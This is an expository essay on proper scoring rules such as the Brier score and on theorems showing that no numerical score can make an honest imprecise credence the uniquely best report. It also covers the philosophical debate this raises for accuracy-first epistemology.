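# Eliciting imprecise or incoherent credences and the limits of proper scoring

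## What does a proper scoring rule assume about the one who reports?

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best when they state the probability they believe. Weather services, experimental economists and public forecasting tournaments use such rules, and engineers use them to train machine-learning models. The guarantee applies only to a forecaster who has exactly one probability for each event and whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Statisticians and philosophers have long asked what happens when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, or when a person's degrees of belief contradict one another. More recently, the same question has come up for language models, because it is unclear whether the probabilities they state reflect any belief.

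A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. Other people can't observe this number, so they have to ask for it, and the person they ask may have reasons to misreport it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how scoring can tempt weather forecasters to do this. Working out which forecast would score well is often easier than working out the weather, so a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do so.

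### The Brier score and honest reporting

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a penalty to a reported forecast once the outcome is known, so lower scores are better. (Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better, which makes no substantive difference.) The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 for rain therefore gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Brier's own formula added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, which doubles these penalties.

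Forecasters do not know the outcome when they report, so they can only compare expected penalties. The expected penalty of a report is the average of its possible penalties, with each one weighted by the forecaster's credence that it will fall due. For a credence p and a report x, that is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

Multiplying out gives p − 2px + x², and completing the square turns this into

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

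Only the first term, (x − p)², depends on the report. It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. The second term is the penalty an honest forecaster still expects because the event is uncertain.

For a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.6, the figures are these:

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
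|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone whose belief is a probability expects a lower penalty from reporting that probability than from reporting anything else. The expected penalty must be strictly lower because a rule that gave every report the same penalty would give no reason to be honest. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. Another is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

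Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would then have an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 for reporting 1. Anyone who thought rain more likely than not would minimize their expected penalty by reporting that it was certain.

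### Why de Finetti gave up bets for scores

The older way to elicit a credence was to make people bet. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probability is personal opinion, imagined a bookmaker who must name a price for a contract that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent then decides whether to buy or sell the contract at that price, and in what quantity. Since the bookmaker may end up on either side, the natural price is the one at which buying and selling look equally good to the bookmaker, and that price is the bookmaker's credence.

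The scheme also tests whether credences fit together. If a bookmaker prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.7, the opponent can sell the bookmaker both contracts for 1.30. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the bookmaker loses 0.30 whether or not it rains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. De Finetti showed that bookmakers are safe from a Dutch book if and only if their credences are coherent, meaning they satisfy the probability axioms. The axioms require that no credence is negative, that logical truths get credence 1, and that when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each.

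The betting game is a flawed way to find out what someone believes, as de Finetti himself came to recognise, because a bookmaker can expect to gain by announcing a dishonest price. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) give a simple case in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*. A bookmaker's fair price for a contract on an event is 0.50, but the bookmaker is confident that the opponent values it at 0.75 and so announces 0.70. The opponent sees a bargain and buys, and the bookmaker receives 0.70 for a contract worth 0.50 by the bookmaker's own credence. An honest price would have brought an expected gain of zero. The announced price is partly a guess about the opponent's opinion, so an observer who reads it as the bookmaker's credence gets the wrong number.

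An opponent who already knows the outcome makes matters worse. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that such an opponent will always take the winning side, so the bookmaker loses at any price strictly between 0 and 1. The loss per contract equals the distance between the price and the outcome, which is the improper rule from the end of the last section's arithmetic. The bookmaker's best plan is again to announce 0 or 1, so the price shows only whether the credence is above or below one half.

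Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, mentions two other worries de Finetti had about betting, that the value of money to a person is not proportional to the amount and that people may not care enough about a bet for it to reveal much. But scoring most directly solves the strategic problem, because forecasters have no opponent. Their score depends only on the number they report and the outcome.

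After changing his method, de Finetti could still argue for coherence by using dominance instead of a sure loss. One report dominates another if it gets a lower penalty whatever happens. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for no rain gets a total penalty of 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it does not. Reporting 0.45 and 0.55 gets 0.605 and 0.405, so it dominates the first, incoherent report. De Finetti proved that every incoherent set of forecasts is dominated and that no coherent set is.

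Schervish and his co-authors note that a forecaster may still misreport under a proper scoring rule if the penalty is paid in a currency whose value depends on the event. For example, if a given penalty hurts twice as much when it rains as when it stays dry, then by the formula above a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain does best to report 0.75.

### Three assumptions

The proof that a forecaster should report honestly under a proper scoring rule rests on three assumptions. The first is that the forecaster's credence in the event is a single number p. The second is that p and the forecaster's other credences obey the probability axioms, since the proof uses them as weights in an average. The third is that the forecaster picks the report with the lowest expected penalty. Each assumption can fail while the others hold.

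One assumption is that the reporter's credence is a single number. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares two coins. One is known to be fair, and everyone agrees that the right credence in heads is 0.5. The only evidence about the other is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Treating all those chances as equally likely and averaging them also gives 0.5. The philosopher James Joyce objects that someone with a credence of 0.5 in the second case acts as if they had reason to rule out the other chances, when they have none. He thinks the evidence calls for an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probabilities (a credal set) instead of one number. Here the set contains every value from 0.05 to 0.95.

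Joyce's view of what the evidence demands is disputed. But if someone has such a belief, the Brier calculation no longer tells them what to report. A report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 on every probability in the set. A report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.47 at one end of the set and 0.11 at the other, and its penalty is lower than that of 0.5 only on probabilities above 0.6. To choose between the two reports, the person needs a further rule for deciding with a set of probabilities, which strict propriety does not supply. Asking for the interval instead does not solve the problem if the penalty is a single real number, because Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no such score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

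Credences can also be incoherent, which is a more familiar problem. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be both wet and windy, perhaps because they picture a storm, but only 0.3 that it will be wet. Every wet and windy day is wet, so the first number should not exceed the second. Each forecast taken alone still has an expected penalty, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the first and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. The problem arises when the person has to weigh up the total penalty for both, which depends on whether the day is wet and windy, wet but calm, or dry. The probability axioms would make the weight for "wet but calm" 0.3 minus 0.4, which is −0.1. A sum with a negative weight is not an average, so the term "expected penalty" no longer has a meaning.

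Reporting 0.35 for both propositions gets a lower total Brier penalty on all three kinds of day than reporting the person's own credences, but an honest forecaster would have to report their own credences.

The last assumption concerns motive and arithmetic, and it has been tested experimentally. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen over a blue one and then asked them to state it, so the experimenters could tell whether a report was false. Students were paid with a chance of winning $8, and that chance was 1 minus the Brier penalty. Under this scheme, even people who dislike risk should want the highest chance possible, which they get by reporting honestly.

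Many students did not report honestly. When the experimenters showed them in detail how each report would affect their chances of winning the prize, 41.5 per cent of reports differed from the known probability, compared with 21.7 per cent when the experimenters said only that truthful reporting was the best policy. The detailed information also pulled reports towards 50 per cent. Some students explained that a report of 50 per cent secured a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and they preferred that to gambling on their own estimate.

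The small size of the incentive helps to explain this. A student who knows that the probability is 0.8 wins 84 per cent of the time by reporting 0.8 and 83 per cent of the time by reporting 0.7. The difference of one percentage point is again (x − p)², with a gap of 0.1. Strict propriety makes the honest report the best one, but reports close to it do almost as well, so a slight preference for safety or a small arithmetic error is enough to change what the student reports.

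It remains unclear how common such misreporting is. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so their result is little evidence of what other participants would do. The economists Healy and Kagel ran experiments with the same payment rule and found very little misreporting on easy questions. When they repeated the original experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen. It would therefore be rash to take 41.5 per cent as a general rate. The incentive is weak whatever the rate, since this follows from the formula.

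### Paying, measuring and training

So far we have treated the score as a payment. People also use scores for two other purposes, and the three assumptions do not apply to those in the same way.

One use of a scoring rule is to measure how accurate a belief is. This assumes nothing about the believer's motives, since nobody needs to be paid or even know that a score exists. Schoenfield describes accuracy as closeness to the truth, so a credence of 0.9 in something true is more accurate than a credence of 0.6 in it, whatever the believer wants or says. This use doesn't assume coherence either, because the measure also applies to incoherent credences. Philosophers use the fact that incoherent credences are dominated to argue for being coherent. The assumption that a credence is a single number is harder to drop, because a measure of distance from the truth that is defined for numbers has to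 be extended before it applies to sets.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for measuring accuracy than for paying people to report honestly. In theory, every strictly proper rule makes honesty the best policy, so an experimenter paying for reports can pick whichever is convenient. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A finding that one forecaster is more accurate may therefore depend on the rule used.

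The other use is to fit a model to data. A statistician adjusts the model's parameters to minimize its average penalty over many recorded outcomes. With the logarithmic score, this is the method of maximum likelihood, and engineers train neural networks that output probabilities in much the same way. The algebra is the same as before, but p is now the frequency with which the event occurs in the data rather than anyone's credence.

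In Brier's table of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. Someone who gave the same forecast every time would have done best with 0.3, which scores 0.42 on his doubled scale. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. Half the difference is 0.01, the square of the gap between 0.2 and 0.3. A program with one adjustable number, fitted to those ten days, would also end up at 0.3. Strict propriety explains why, but it gives no reason to think that the program believes anything about rain. Finding out whether a large neural network believes its forecasts requires a different kind of evidence.

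## Why can no numerical score make an honest interval the uniquely best report?

Suppose a forecaster's belief about rain is the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, and a scorer wants the forecaster to report that interval rather than a single number inside it. The obvious approach is to extend the Brier score to intervals. A single number such as 0.5 then counts as an interval of zero width, [0.5, 0.5], and keeps its usual penalty. The right penalty for wider intervals is much less obvious.

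### Some scores that fail

One suggestion is to score whichever end of the interval turns out to be closer to the truth. This gives [0.25, 0.75] a penalty of 0.0625 whether or not it rains. But it gives [0, 1] a penalty of zero in both cases, so forecasters can get a perfect score by claiming to know nothing.

Scoring an interval by the end further from the truth has the opposite effect. Seidenfeld and colleagues calculate that [0.25, 0.75] then gets a penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while the single number 0.5 gets 1/4. Any number strictly inside an interval is closer to the truth than the interval's further end, so it dominates the interval.

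They also considered scoring the two ends separately and adding the results. In their version, the lower end gets an extra penalty of 1 if the event does not happen, and the upper end gets one if it does, so every total rises by exactly 1. The report [0, 1] then totals 2, while reporting 0.5 for both ends totals 1.5. In general, an interval with midpoint m and half-width h has a total penalty 2h² higher than reporting m for both ends, so again nobody has a reason to report an interval.

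Since scoring the better end favours wide intervals, a scorer might correct it by charging for width. Let the charge be k times the width. A symmetric interval [x, 1 − x] has width 1 − 2x, and its better end is a distance x from the truth whether or not it rains. Its penalty is therefore

x² + k(1 − 2x) = (x − k)² + k(1 − k).

For any k up to 1/2, this is lowest when x equals k. The right-hand side is the same as the expected Brier penalty in the last section, with k in place of the forecaster's credence. But the scorer chooses k, so forecasters with symmetric intervals do best to report the scorer's number instead of their own. If k is 0.25, the report [0.25, 0.75] receives a penalty of 0.1875 whatever happens and dominates every other symmetric interval. A forecaster whose honest interval is [0.4, 0.6] would receive a penalty of 0.21 for reporting it.

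Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, find the same problem in a score that the philosopher Jason Konek proposed. The score is a weighted average of the penalties for the most accurate and least accurate probabilities in the set. With a weight of 3/4 on the most accurate one, [0.2, 0.8] gets a penalty of 0.19 whatever happens, while 0.5 and [0, 1] both get 0.25. For intervals centred on 0.5, this average equals the penalty for the more accurate endpoint plus a quarter of the interval's width.

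The penalty for width does not have to be proportional to the width. But each interval centred on 0.5 gets the same score whether or not it rains, so one will dominate another unless they all get the same score. The single number 0.5 scores 0.25, so they must all score 0.25. The penalty for an interval of width w must therefore be (2w − w²)/4.

| Scoring method | 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.25, 0.75] | [0, 1] |
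|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better end | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Worse end | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Both ends added, plus 1 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 1.625 | 2 |
| Better end plus 0.25w | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Better end plus (2w − w²)/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the last of these rules, honestly reporting a symmetric interval does no better or worse than reporting 0.5. An asymmetric interval still does worse than some single number. For example, [0.5, 1] gets a penalty of 0.1875 if it rains and 0.4375 if it stays dry, whereas 0.57 gets about 0.18 and 0.32.

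### Why no continuous score can work

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no formula can make an honest interval the uniquely best report if the penalty is a real number that varies continuously with the ends of the interval. Continuity means that a small enough change to either end changes the penalty only slightly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

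Let R and S be two different intervals, and suppose that S's penalty is no higher than R's whether it rains or stays dry. Then someone whose belief is R has no reason to report R rather than S, however they weigh rain against dry weather. So if an honest interval is always to be the uniquely best report, then for any two different reports, one must have the lower penalty if it rains and the other if it stays dry. This is a weak requirement, since it assumes nothing about how a person with a set of probabilities makes decisions, except that they don't prefer a report whose penalty is never lower than the alternative's.

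It follows that no two reports can have the same penalty if it rains. If they did, the one with the lower penalty in dry weather would be at least as good in both cases, and if their dry-weather penalties were also equal, the score would not distinguish them. Each interval must therefore have a different penalty for rain. But an interval has two ends that can vary independently, and no continuous function can assign a different number to every pair of ends.

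Take the intervals [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8], and suppose their penalties for rain are 0.5 and 0.1. (Any two different numbers would do.) There are at least two ways to change the lower interval gradually into the higher one:

- Raise the upper end from 0.4 to 0.8, and then raise the lower end from 0.2 to 0.6.
- Raise the lower end until the interval shrinks to the single number 0.4, slide that number up to 0.6, and then raise the upper end to 0.8.

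These routes share only their first and last intervals. The penalty changes continuously from 0.5 to 0.1 along each route, so it must equal 0.3 somewhere on each. Two different intervals therefore have the same penalty for rain, which contradicts the requirement.

Single-number forecasts avoid the problem because there is only one route between any two of them. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 means passing through every number in between, and the Brier penalty if it rains can fall steadily all the way.

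The theorem depends on continuity, because a discontinuous rule can give every interval different penalties. For instance, a scorer could interleave the decimal digits of the two ends to get a number N, so that 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.2755. The penalty is then 1 − N if it rains and N if it stays dry. No two intervals get the same penalties and none dominates another, so the rule meets the requirement above. But raising the lower end of [0.1999, 0.8] to 0.2 makes N jump from about 0.19 to 0.28, which is an absurd response to such a small change. The rule is also improper for ordinary forecasters and gives no one a reason to be honest. Anyone with a credence above one half expects a lower penalty the higher N is, and so does best to report that rain is certain.

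This example might suggest that some less silly discontinuous rule could succeed.

### Schoenfield's matching forecast

Schoenfield rules this out for any score that treats single-number forecasts sensibly. Her proof requires continuity only for those forecasts, and the penalties for intervals can jump about as much as they like. She measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is best and 0 is worst. In terms of penalties, with the scale reversed, she has three conditions:

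- **Extension.** For single-number forecasts, the score agrees with some plausible ordinary score. It gives a penalty of 0 for complete confidence in the truth and 1 for complete confidence in a falsehood, and it is continuous in between.
- **Boundedness.** The penalties for all reports, including imprecise ones, lie between 0 and 1.
- **Probabilistic Admissibility.** If a report consists only of coherent credences, no other report does better on one outcome and at least as well on all the others.

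The Brier score meets the first two conditions, so it can serve as the example. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is again somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95, and some rule, by whatever method, gives the report [0.05, 0.95] a penalty of 0.36 if the coin lands heads. The single number 0.4 gets 0.36 on heads and 0.16 on tails. If the interval got less than 0.16 on tails, it would tie with 0.4 on heads and beat it on tails, which Probabilistic Admissibility forbids. If the interval got more than 0.16, then 0.4 would beat it in the same way. So the interval must get exactly 0.16, and it ties with 0.4 however the coin lands.

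The same argument works for penalties other than 0.36. If the interval's penalty on heads is r, some single number has the same penalty on heads, because the penalties for single numbers vary continuously from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score that number is 1 − √r, so the interval's penalty on tails must be (1 − √r)² if neither report is to dominate the other. If the rule also treats heads and tails alike, then for an interval symmetric around 0.5, r must be 0.25 and the matching number is 0.5. This is why the tapering penalty for width ended in a tie. Any other rule that extends the Brier score and treats the two outcomes alike must also produce a tie for symmetric intervals, or let some report dominate another.

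Boundedness is less restrictive than it may look. The proof uses it to ensure that some single number gets the same penalty as the interval. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, but its penalties for single numbers take every value from zero upwards. So if an interval's penalty on heads is finite and at least zero, some single number still gets the same penalty on heads.

The result depends mainly on Probabilistic Admissibility. Schoenfield's argument for this condition is aimed at people who believe in imprecise credences. They think any set of probabilities could be the right response to the evidence, so it would be odd for them to accept a measure on which such a belief is dominated. A scorer has a more practical reason to accept the condition, since forecasters who want low penalties will avoid dominated reports.

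Schoenfield thus allows ties and proves that they are unavoidable, while Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane rule out ties and derive a contradiction. For a scorer the result is much the same. A forecaster with the interval [0.05, 0.95] can report a single number instead, and no numerical score that meets the conditions will ever make the substitution costly. The number may depend on the scoring rule, but a forecaster facing a known rule can work it out. (Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to reject imprecise credences or only a reason not to measure them with numbers.)

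### More than two outcomes

Schoenfield's proof works for a proposition and its negation, but Berger and Das point out that it does not carry over directly to richer sets of possibilities. Suppose someone has beliefs about both whether the coin is fair and how it will land, which gives four cases: fair and heads, fair and tails, biased and heads, and biased and tails. A forecast that assigns a single number to each case might tie with an imprecise one if the coin is fair and lands heads. The imprecise forecast could still do better if the coin is fair and lands tails, provided it does worse in one of the other cases. Neither forecast would then dominate the other.

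If the score is continuous for all reports, the earlier argument about dimensions still works. With three outcomes, each report has three penalties, one for each outcome. Reports that neither tie with nor dominate one another must have penalties that lie on a two-dimensional surface. But the sets of probabilities that form a disc are a three-dimensional family, because it takes two numbers to locate a disc's centre and a third to give its radius. No continuous function can map a three-dimensional family one-to-one into a surface.

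Berger and Das score one proposition at a time instead of assuming continuity for imprecise reports. An imprecise belief gives each proposition a set of credences, and the proposition is either true or false, so there are again only two outcomes. For each outcome, some single number gets the same penalty as the set, and they prove that it must be the same number for both. Suppose 0.3 matched the set when the proposition was true and 0.5 matched it when the proposition was false. Then 0.4 would be closer to the truth than the matching number in both cases, so it would dominate the set. If the numbers were swapped, the set would dominate 0.4. Both are impossible if no set of credences dominates another.

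They then assume that the overall penalty depends only on the penalties for the individual propositions. Two belief states that tie on every proposition must therefore tie overall. So every imprecise belief state, over any number of outcomes, has a precise counterpart that gets the same penalty whatever happens.

This precise counterpart can be incoherent. Someone who knows nothing about how a die is biased might have the interval [0, 1] for each side. Since the penalty for a proposition depends only on the credences in it and on whether it is true, a single number c matches [0, 1] for every side of every die. The matching credences add up to 4c for a four-sided die and 5c for a five-sided die. These sums cannot both equal 1, so the precise counterpart is incoherent for at least one of the dice. By a result like the one de Finetti proved for the Brier score, some coherent forecast dominates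 that incoherent counterpart, and therefore the imprecise belief as well.

Under the Brier score, if c is 1/4, total ignorance about the four-sided die gets the same penalty as a credence of 1/4 in each side. But for a five-sided die, total ignorance gets a penalty of 0.8125 whichever side comes up, while a credence of 0.2 in each side gets 0.8. If c is 1/2, as a coin would require, total ignorance about the four-sided die gets 1, while a credence of 1/4 in each side gets 0.75. In the last two cases, a forecaster who honestly reports complete ignorance is certain to do worse than one who reports an equal credence in each side.

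The assumption about overall penalties is the most questionable part of this argument, and Berger and Das discuss a case that challenges it. In a set of coherent credence functions, the credences in heads and in tails each range from 0.2 to 0.8. Adding one incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both leaves the two ranges unchanged, so the overall penalty has to stay the same despite the incoherence. A score that took account of how the credences in a set fit together would avoid this consequence, and their theorem would not apply to it. They still defend the assumption, arguing that the accuracy of a whole belief state should depend only on the accuracy of its parts.

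### When every probability in the set has a say

A different proof does not require continuity, bounds, or separate scores for each proposition. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, begin with the forecaster's expected penalties, one for each probability in the forecaster's set. They call a score proper if the honest report does at least as well as any other report under every probability in the set, and strictly proper if it also does better under at least one.

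No score can be strictly proper in this sense. Suppose one forecaster's credence in rain is exactly 0.6 and another's is the interval [0.6, 0.8]. Strict propriety requires the first forecaster to expect a lower penalty from reporting 0.6 than from reporting [0.6, 0.8]. But 0.6 is also in the second forecaster's interval, so the expected penalty for reporting [0.6, 0.8], calculated with probability 0.6, must be no higher than the penalty for reporting 0.6. These two requirements contradict each other.

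Singh and colleagues go further and prove that any proper score, even one that isn't strictly proper, must be constant. Their proof uses a completely ignorant forecaster, whose set contains every probability from 0 to 1. The set includes 1, and at that probability a report's expected penalty is its penalty if it rains. So the report [0, 1] must do at least as well as every other report if it rains. The set also includes 0, so the same holds if it stays dry.

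Now take any other forecaster whose set contains a probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The expected penalty for this forecaster's honest report, calculated with p, must be no higher than that for [0, 1]. But the penalty for [0, 1] is no higher than that for the honest report in either rain or dry weather, and p gives some weight to both, so the two reports must have the same penalty in each case. All such honest reports therefore have the same penalties as one another, and it makes no difference to the score which of them a forecaster gives.

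Singh and colleagues state the result for all forecasts, which is slightly too strong, because a report that rules out an outcome can get a higher penalty if that outcome happens. For example, a rule could give a penalty of 1 to anyone who reported that rain was impossible on a day when it rained, and 0 to everyone else. This rule is proper by their definition and not quite constant, but it cannot distinguish [0.25, 0.75] from [0.4, 0.6] or from 0.5.

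Their definition is demanding, since the probabilities in a set often disagree about which report is better, and Singh and colleagues themselves trace the impossibility to this disagreement. But the impossibility remains under a reasonable weaker standard, which requires only that no other report be better according to every probability in the set, because the proofs by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane and by Schoenfield do not require those probabilities to agree.

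### What the theorems leave open

All these proofs assume that the penalty for each outcome is a real number. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane themselves found a strictly proper score for intervals by making the penalty an ordered list of numbers instead. They compare these lists entry by entry, the way a dictionary orders words.

But giving up numerical scores is not enough on its own. Schoenfield considers scores of any kind that depend only on the credences in a report and on which propositions are true. For the coin of unknown bias, the imprecise forecaster has the interval [0.05, 0.95] for both heads and tails. However the coin lands, one of these propositions is true and the other false, so the interval report gets the same score either way. A report of 0.5 for each also gets the same score either way. If the interval report scored better than the 0.5 report on heads, it would also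 score better on tails and would therefore dominate the 0.5 report. Probabilistic Admissibility rules this out, so the interval report cannot score better on either outcome. Berger and Das extend this to any finite number of outcomes. If any two scores are comparable, a report that gives the same interval to all n outcomes must tie with one that gives each of them 1/n. The dictionary-style score avoids this result only because it takes the propositions in a fixed order, so that a credence of 0.5 in both heads and tails gets a different score depending on how the coin lands.

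The proofs also assume that the report and the outcome together determine the penalty. Singh and colleagues obtain a strictly proper score by adding a random draw that affects the penalty and also determines how the forecaster weighs the probabilities in the set against one another. Randomness alone would not help, because a forecaster could average over the draw to get one expected penalty for each outcome, and the theorems apply to those averages.

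Finally, a scorer can ask for a single number instead of an interval from a forecaster whose decision rule is known. What the scorer can learn from that number depends on the rule. Forecasters who use Γ-maximin choose the report with the best worst-case expected result over the probabilities in their interval. Schervish and colleagues show that with the Brier score such a forecaster reports the number in the interval closest to 0.5, so beliefs of [0.6, 0.8] and [0.6, 0.9] both lead to a report of 0.6. Other forecasters may accept any report that is E-admissible, meaning that it is best according to at least one probability in the interval. For them the acceptable reports are exactly the probabilities in the interval, so a scorer who could find out all of those reports, and not just the one the forecaster gives, would know the whole belief.

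## Does the impossibility count against imprecise belief or against the way it is scored?

A tie between an honest interval and a single number is a practical nuisance for someone who pays for forecasts, but for some philosophers it threatens a theory of rational belief. Accuracy-first epistemologists hold that a rule of rational belief is justified only if following it helps people get closer to the truth. They build on de Finetti's proof that every incoherent set of forecasts is dominated by some coherent set. De Finetti's forecasters wanted to minimize a penalty, and critics objected that this practical aim cannot show what it is rational to believe. In 1998 Joyce answered by treating the penalty as a measure of how far a belief is from the truth. On that reading, the proof shows that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be, whatever the facts.

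Joyce also thinks that unspecific evidence calls for imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he cannot keep both views without giving up something else he accepts.

### Six conditions that cannot all hold

They state the conflict as an inconsistency between six conditions on beliefs about a single proposition:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, such as an interval. |
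| Quantifiability | The inaccuracy of a belief is a single non-negative number. |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true. |
| Continuity | Intervals that differ very little are nearly equal in inaccuracy. |
| Admissibility | Anyone who regards a belief as rational must also regard as rational any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth. |
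| Strict immodesty | A rational person regards their own belief as the only rational one. |

"Rational" here refers only to accuracy, so it leaves open how well the evidence supports a belief. Admissibility and strict immodesty together imply that no belief is at least as accurate as another in every possible case. As the last section showed, no continuous numerical score can meet this condition for intervals.

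Wheeler (2015), in *Philosophical Foundations of Imprecise Probability*, sorts the conditions by what dropping them would mean. Admissibility and extensionality are central to the accuracy-first programme, and defenders of imprecise credences are committed to imprecision. Someone who wants to combine the accuracy-first programme with imprecise credences therefore has to give up continuity, quantifiability or strict immodesty.

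Continuity looks like the easiest condition to give up, but doing so means accepting more than a few jumps in the score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that a score meeting the other five conditions must jump somewhere within every range of intervals, however narrow. A jump might be justified where an interval shrinks to a single number, since a precise credence may reflect much better evidence. But even among intervals whose ends lie within 0.001 of 0.3 and 0.6, some tiny change in the belief would have to change its accuracy abruptly, and it is hard to think of a reason why it should. Allowing infinite penalties does not avoid the problem, because the proof covers them too.

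### Joyce gives up numerical accuracy

To illustrate the case for imprecision, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn containing ten balls. You saw that three are red, but you know nothing about the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing red is therefore at least 0.3, and your evidence does not narrow it down further. Joyce holds that your credence should be no more definite than your evidence, so it should cover everything from 0.3 to 1. The width of the interval roughly measures how unspecific the evidence is. The set need not be an interval, though. If you find a coin outside a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads, your credal set should arguably contain just those two numbers.

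Joyce told Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler that he rejects quantifiability as a general condition. He thinks a single number can measure the inaccuracy of a precise credence but not, in general, that of an imprecise one. They suggest his reason may be that an indeterminate belief should be an indeterminate distance from the truth. Under the Brier score, the inaccuracy of a credence of [1/3, 2/3] in a true proposition would then be the whole range from 1/9 to 4/9.

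They object that this reasoning also applies to precise credences. Suppose Jim is confident that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. He is right about Seattle and wrong about Munich. Measuring his overall accuracy requires deciding how much each proposition counts, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that depends on a person's interests. So two or more precise credences have no natural overall accuracy either.

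The accuracy argument for coherence relies on adding penalties. In the earlier example, credences of 0.45 in rain and 0.55 in no rain dominated 0.6 and 0.7. If it rains, the change from 0.6 to 0.45 raises one penalty from 0.16 to 0.3025, while the change from 0.7 to 0.55 lowers the other from 0.49 to 0.3025. The coherent pair is better only when the two penalties are added, so someone who refuses to add them cannot say that the incoherent pair is worse.

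Sets of penalties are also hard to compare. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield consider the proposal that one belief is more accurate than another only if every probability in it is more accurate than every probability in the other. They imagine Delia, whose evidence supports her credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets. The interval [0, 1] contains 0.1, so by this standard it is no less accurate, and Delia adopts it. The interval also contains 0.9, so she then moves to 0.9, which she finds more fun to believe, without having learned anything. A different method of comparison might block these moves, but Joyce would have to supply and defend one.

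### Pettigrew and Leitgeb give up imprecision

Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb draw the opposite conclusion. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report in a footnote that both philosophers, in conversation, took the theorem as another reason to reject imprecise credences. This fits well with their published account, which treats a credence as a person's best estimate of a truth value (1 for a truth, 0 for a falsehood). A belief and its target are then on the same scale, and the gap between them is a number.

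Suppose one person has tossed a coin dozens of times and judged it fair, while another has never seen it. A strict defender of precise credences would assign both people a credence of 0.5 in heads, which seems to ignore how much more the first person knows.

The usual reply is that the two people differ in how they respond to new evidence. If the second person starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, a single toss landing heads raises their credence in heads from 0.5 to about 0.67. For someone who started the same way but has since seen fifty heads and fifty tails, it rises only to about 0.505. Joyce would still object to the starting point, because nothing in the second person's evidence supports treating the chances as equally likely.

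One can reject imprecise credences without requiring an exact credence in every proposition. Writing before the 2016 US election, Schoenfield found it implausible that anyone should have a credence of exactly 0.63451 that Hillary Clinton would be the next president. But the endpoints of an interval from 0.3423 to 0.8746 are just as arbitrary. She suggests that it may sometimes be indeterminate what attitude a person has. She also doubts that sets of probabilities describe a distinct state of mind, partly because there is no agreed account of how people in such a state would act differently from people with precise credences.

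### Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler weaken immodesty

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would keep imprecise credences and numerical accuracy and give up strict immodesty. Suppose Jules has a credence of 0.9 in rain and Jim has 0.901. Strict immodesty implies that each should regard the other's credence as irrational, which seems too demanding. The same problem arises with intervals, since Jules could have [0.85, 0.95] and Jim [0.8499, 0.95].

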